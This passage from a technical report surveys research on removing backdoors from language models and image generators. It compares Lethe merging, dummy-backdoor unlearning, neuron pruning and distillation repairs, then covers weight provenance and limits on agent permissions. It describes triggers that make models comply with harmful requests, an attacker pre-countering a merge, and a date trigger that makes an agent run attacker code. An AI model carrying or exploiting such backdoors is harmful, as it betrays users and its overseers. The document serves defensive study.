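Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured how much of a backdoor remains after fine-tuning. They planted backdoors that made the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. When the trigger was a random string, the attack success rate fell only from 84% to 58%. When the trigger was Shakespearean style, it fell from 93% to 88%. Backdoors also outlasted safety training in *Sleeper Agents* and partly survived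 retraining on an unrelated task in *MetaBackdoor*.

When the trigger was a sentence structure, a direct question beginning with a word such as "how" or "why", the rate fell much further, from 78% to 24%. Some of the refusal examples probably had this form, so training on them would have directly weakened the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the formula, because h · k is large when a clean example resembles a triggered one.

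The same should hold for a semantic trigger that appears in ordinary data. If a model slants its answers about a politician, training on fair answers about that politician should weaken the slant, while training on recipes should not. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that clean data often don't contain the trigger. One of their backdoors responded to a scenario, such as a conversation about robbery or drugs. Clean fine-tuning lowered its success rate from 65% to 22% on GPT-2 XL, from 38% to 18.5% on Llama 2, and from 75% to 55% on a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. The training conversations came from a collection of helpful answers, which probably contained few about robbery.

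It is less clear whether backdoors made by editing weights survive fine-tuning. In the original BadEdit study, a film-review backdoor in GPT-2 XL fully survived it. But when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a BadEdit backdoor in the same model, its success rate fell from 98.4% to 1.5%. The two studies may have used different training settings, so neither result shows what a typical user's fine-tuning would do. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a backdoor that required several trigger words at once still succeeded every time on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. Clean text is even less likely to contain the whole combination than a single trigger word.

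### Diluting the backdoor with clean weights

Lethe, the removal method that Chen and colleagues propose, doesn't train the suspect model. The defender takes a clean copy of the original model, fine-tunes it with LoRA on a small set of clean examples, and merges the result with the suspect model. In the simplest version, the merged weights are a weighted average:

merged = t · clean + (1 − t) · suspect

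Both models started from the same original, so averaging their weights keeps the original weights and shrinks the attacker's changes, halving them at t = 0.5. Suppose the correct label for a review normally leads by 4 points, and the trigger adds 6 points to the attacker's label, which then wins by 2. If halving the changes also halves the trigger's effect, and the clean model preserves the normal lead, the correct label wins by 1. By default, Lethe averages along an arc instead of a straight line, which gives nearly the same result when the two sets of weights point in almost the same direction.

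Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The definitions do little by themselves. Against the backdoor with several trigger words on GPT-2 XL, definitions alone lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 91.8%, while merging alone lowered it to 3.8%.

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five models with up to 7 billion weights. On GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1, Lethe left every attack on a classification task with a success rate below 7%. The rate for backdoors made by editing weights fell to about 2% on average. The scenario backdoor was harder to remove, with a success rate of 8% to 16% remaining.

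Ordinary accuracy usually fell by less than three percentage points, if at all. One exception was a DeepSeek-R1 model whose backdoor had worked only 5% of the time. Lethe removed the backdoor completely but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 93% to 79%.

An attacker who expects Lethe can counteract the merge in advance by training a clean model and subtracting it from the backdoored one. On an emotion-labelling task, this raised the attack's success rate after Lethe from 1–4% to 11–15% on the same three models. Lethe still helped a lot, but one success in eight would probably satisfy an attacker who can keep trying.

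The need for a clean original model is a bigger limitation. Someone who has one, along with clean examples, could train it on those examples and use the result instead of the suspect model. Merging is worthwhile only if the suspect model has a useful ability that training on the small clean dataset can't produce. If the original was poisoned, both models contain the backdoor, and averaging them doesn't dilute it.

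### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues' own method needs neither the trigger nor a clean original. They suspected that backdoors with the same goal work in similar ways inside a model, even if their triggers look nothing alike. To test this, they measured how a trigger t changes the model's internal vectors:

change(t) = average over x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

Here h(x) is the vector at one layer for the prompt x. For two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a style, the similarity was often between 0.6 and 0.8. All these backdoors made the model answer harmful requests.

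To exploit this similarity, the defender first plants a dummy backdoor with the same goal and a trigger of their choice, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger. This removes the dummy backdoor and, if the two backdoors share a mechanism, also weakens the unknown one. Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. The table shows the attack success rates before and after the defense, and the average score from 0 to 10 that GPT-4o gave the models' ordinary answers.

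| Model | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 1% | 93% → 7% | 78% → 2% | 5.18 → 5.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% → 1% | 88% → 3% | 75% → 1% | 5.14 → 5.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 78% → 0% | 87% → 1% | 55% → 0% | 4.60 → 4.08 |

The method nearly eliminated every backdoor, but Mistral's answers became about 11% worse. Each figure comes from a single run with 99 test prompts, so small differences mean little.

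The defender has to guess the attacker's goal. When the dummy made the model insult the user and the unknown backdoor made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, but made no difference on Mistral. Someone worried about hidden advertising would therefore need a dummy that advertises, and it is unclear whether removing a dummy that advertises kettles would also remove a backdoor that advertises medicines. Iwahana and colleagues did not test topic triggers, edited weights, or an attacker who deliberately makes the backdoor work differently from the dummy they expect the defender to use.

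### Weakening the neurons a trigger relies on

A third approach looks for the neurons that carry the backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) first search for short strings that make a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. They then compare each neuron's average activation with and without such a string, and select the neuron if

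A(trigger) − A(normal) > η and [A(trigger) − A(normal)] / A(normal) > λ

With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, the method selects a neuron whose activation goes from 2 to 4, since it rises by 2 and doubles, but not one whose activation goes from 10 to 11.5, since it rises by only 15%. In some layers, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign. It then multiplies the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small factor.

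Li and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights and four attacks, two of which edited the weights directly. With the attackers' own triggers, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65.2% to 2.5%. Llama 2 had the highest remaining rate, at 10.5%. On a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, the rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The models often kept more than 97% of their scores on tests of conversation, coding and everyday requests.

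All the triggers were explicit words or phrases. Virtual Prompt Injection normally uses a topic as its trigger, but here the attack used a fixed phrase. The search also assumes that the attacker wants the model to answer harmful requests, so it would need a different objective to find a planted opinion.

Two details make the results harder to apply. Li and colleagues accepted a string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a defender who doesn't know that trigger can't measure. They also list the factor for weakening neurons as 0.01 in their settings but recommend 0.1 elsewhere. The difference matters because they found that very low values ruined the models' ordinary abilities.

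The search builds on a technique that can also find strings that make clean models misbehave. A successful search is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, and applying the method to every download would sometimes weaken neurons in clean models.

### Unlearning a trigger in an image generator

The original classifier attack used distillation to preserve a network's ordinary behaviour while planting a backdoor. Distillation can also help remove a backdoor. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a copy of a text classifier to disagree with the backdoored version on inputs that a detector has flagged. Disagreement is useful when there are only a few possible labels, but it provides little information about what a generative model should produce instead.

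Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, therefore give the image generator a correct output to imitate. A backdoored model still draws normal pictures when the trigger is absent, so it can act as its own teacher. The teacher receives "a castle on a hill", the student receives the same prompt with the trigger, and training makes this sum small:

L = (1 − α) · difference in predicted noise + α · difference in cross-attention maps

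The teacher's prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the teacher has no attention map for it. Training the student's map for the trigger towards either random noise or a black image gave the best results.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two backdoors planted by training, and people judged the pictures from 100 prompts. The reported removal rates of 100% for a pasted patch and 93% for a black-and-white style come from different versions of the method. The black-image version removed 98% for the patch and 93% for the style, while the noise version removed 100% and 85%. Distillation without attention maps achieved 97% and 90%, so the maps may add little. An automatic score for picture quality rose slightly after removal, but it doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt.

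This method works only if the defender knows at least part of the trigger and the trigger adds no meaning to the prompt. If the trigger is "dog", deleting it from "a dog on a red sofa" means the teacher is no longer prompted to draw a dog.

The repair method in *Backdoor Sentinel* avoids this problem by using a second model. Wang and colleagues start with one prompt that their detector has flagged. A language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original description and add details, so the trigger stays in place even though nobody has identified it. A reference model and the suspect model each draw every prompt. The suspect is then fine-tuned for 50 steps on the part of the denoising process where the detector found unusual jumps, with the loss

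L = ‖ε̂(reference) − ε‖² + λ · cos(ε̂(reference), ε̂(suspect))

Here ε̂ is the noise that the suspect model predicts for a noisy version of either picture, and ε is the noise added to the reference picture. The first term trains the suspect model to produce what the reference model produced. The second pushes its predictions for the two pictures apart, to disrupt the process that generates the attacker's picture. With the first term alone, 39% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with 1.5% for the full method.

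| Backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Attack success | FID on ordinary prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100% → 0% | 39.3 → 43.5 |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 100% → 0% | 41.2 → 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 47% → 4% | 36.3 → 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 93% → 2% | 54.8 → 35.1 |

Wang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as mild. The average FID hardly changed, but only because the repair greatly improved the DreamBooth model, which offset a decline for the other three backdoors.

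The most relevant result for data-free attacks is the EvilEdit test, in which the edited model drew a zebra when asked for a "beautiful dog". An older method that erases the link between a phrase and its meaning lowered the attack's success rate to 0.6%, but it couldn't make the model draw the dog again, and it raised the FID on ordinary prompts to 112. The reference model supplies the missing information about what a beautiful dog should look like.

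The reference model in these tests was Stable Diffusion 1.4, the clean original of the model being repaired. A service that had customised its model might have no equally good reference for its own subjects and styles. The repair also can't start until the detector flags a triggered prompt.

### Which backdoors do these tests cover?

| Method | Edited weights | Semantic trigger | What the defender needs |
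|---|---|---|---|
| Lethe | Yes | A conversation scenario, with 8% to 16% success remaining | A clean original and clean examples |
| Dummy backdoor | No | Style and sentence structure, but no topic | The attacker's goal |
| Neuron pruning | Yes | No | The attacker's goal |
| *Sealing The Backdoor* | No | No | At least part of the trigger |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | Yes | An ordinary phrase for an animal | A flagged prompt and a reference model |

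None of these tests covered an opinion planted by editing a model's weights, or a single false fact. Merging the model with a clean original would probably weaken both, since the original contains neither. If the owner knows which fact is wrong, a second edit could correct it directly.

### Knowing where the weights came from

Microsoft gave advice on protecting models and agents from backdoors along with its Lazarus demonstration. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher there, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He emphasised provenance, which means knowing where a model came from and whether anyone changed it on the way to the user.

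People who download a model can start protecting themselves by getting it from the original developer's account, not a copy with a similar name, and by checking which base model a fine-tuned version came from. Good records of a model's origin make it harder for a stranger to substitute an altered copy, but they can't reveal poisoned training data that the developer never noticed.

A digital signature lets users check part of this record. The developer runs the weight files through a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The user recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the developer's public key. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint, so the check would detect a six-weight edit as reliably as a complete replacement.

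A valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files. An impostor can sign a backdoored model with a different key, so the user has to know which key to expect. Anyone who steals the real key can sign anything. A developer whose training was compromised will unknowingly sign the backdoored model, and every check will succeed.

Companies that train their own models face a similar risk. Microsoft warns that an attacker could reach the weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. It recommends comparing every saved version with its declared base model before use and after each update. Comparing weights is better at exposing direct edits than backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Companies should also store the trusted copy separately, since an attacker who can replace both files can make them match.

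### Limiting what a backdoored model can do

If the original developer is compromised, checks on the files may find nothing wrong. Limits on what the running system can do still help, because they don't depend on how the backdoor got into the model. In one of Microsoft's examples, a change of date activates the backdoor during a routine task, and the agent downloads and runs the attacker's code with the permissions it already has.

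To guard against this, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need. An agent that only summarises documents, for example, does not need permission to send email. Microsoft also recommends running the code that agents write in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, and restricting outgoing network traffic, which can block the download or stop stolen data from leaving.

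Some agents need dangerous permissions. A programming agent, for example, has to run commands, and a website it is allowed to visit can still deliver harmful code. Microsoft recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. This works only if the person can recognise a harmful request and is still paying attention. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the reviewer will see about one malicious request every 100 days, after thousands of harmless ones.

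These limits also cover only the model's own actions, not what people do with its answers. A sandbox can limit the damage from insecure code during testing, but the vulnerability remains when a programmer copies the code into a finished product. A hospital can keep a model out of its prescription system, but a doctor can still prescribe a drug because of a falsehood planted in the model. The hospital needs to check the model's answers about drugs against a source that doesn't depend on the model.
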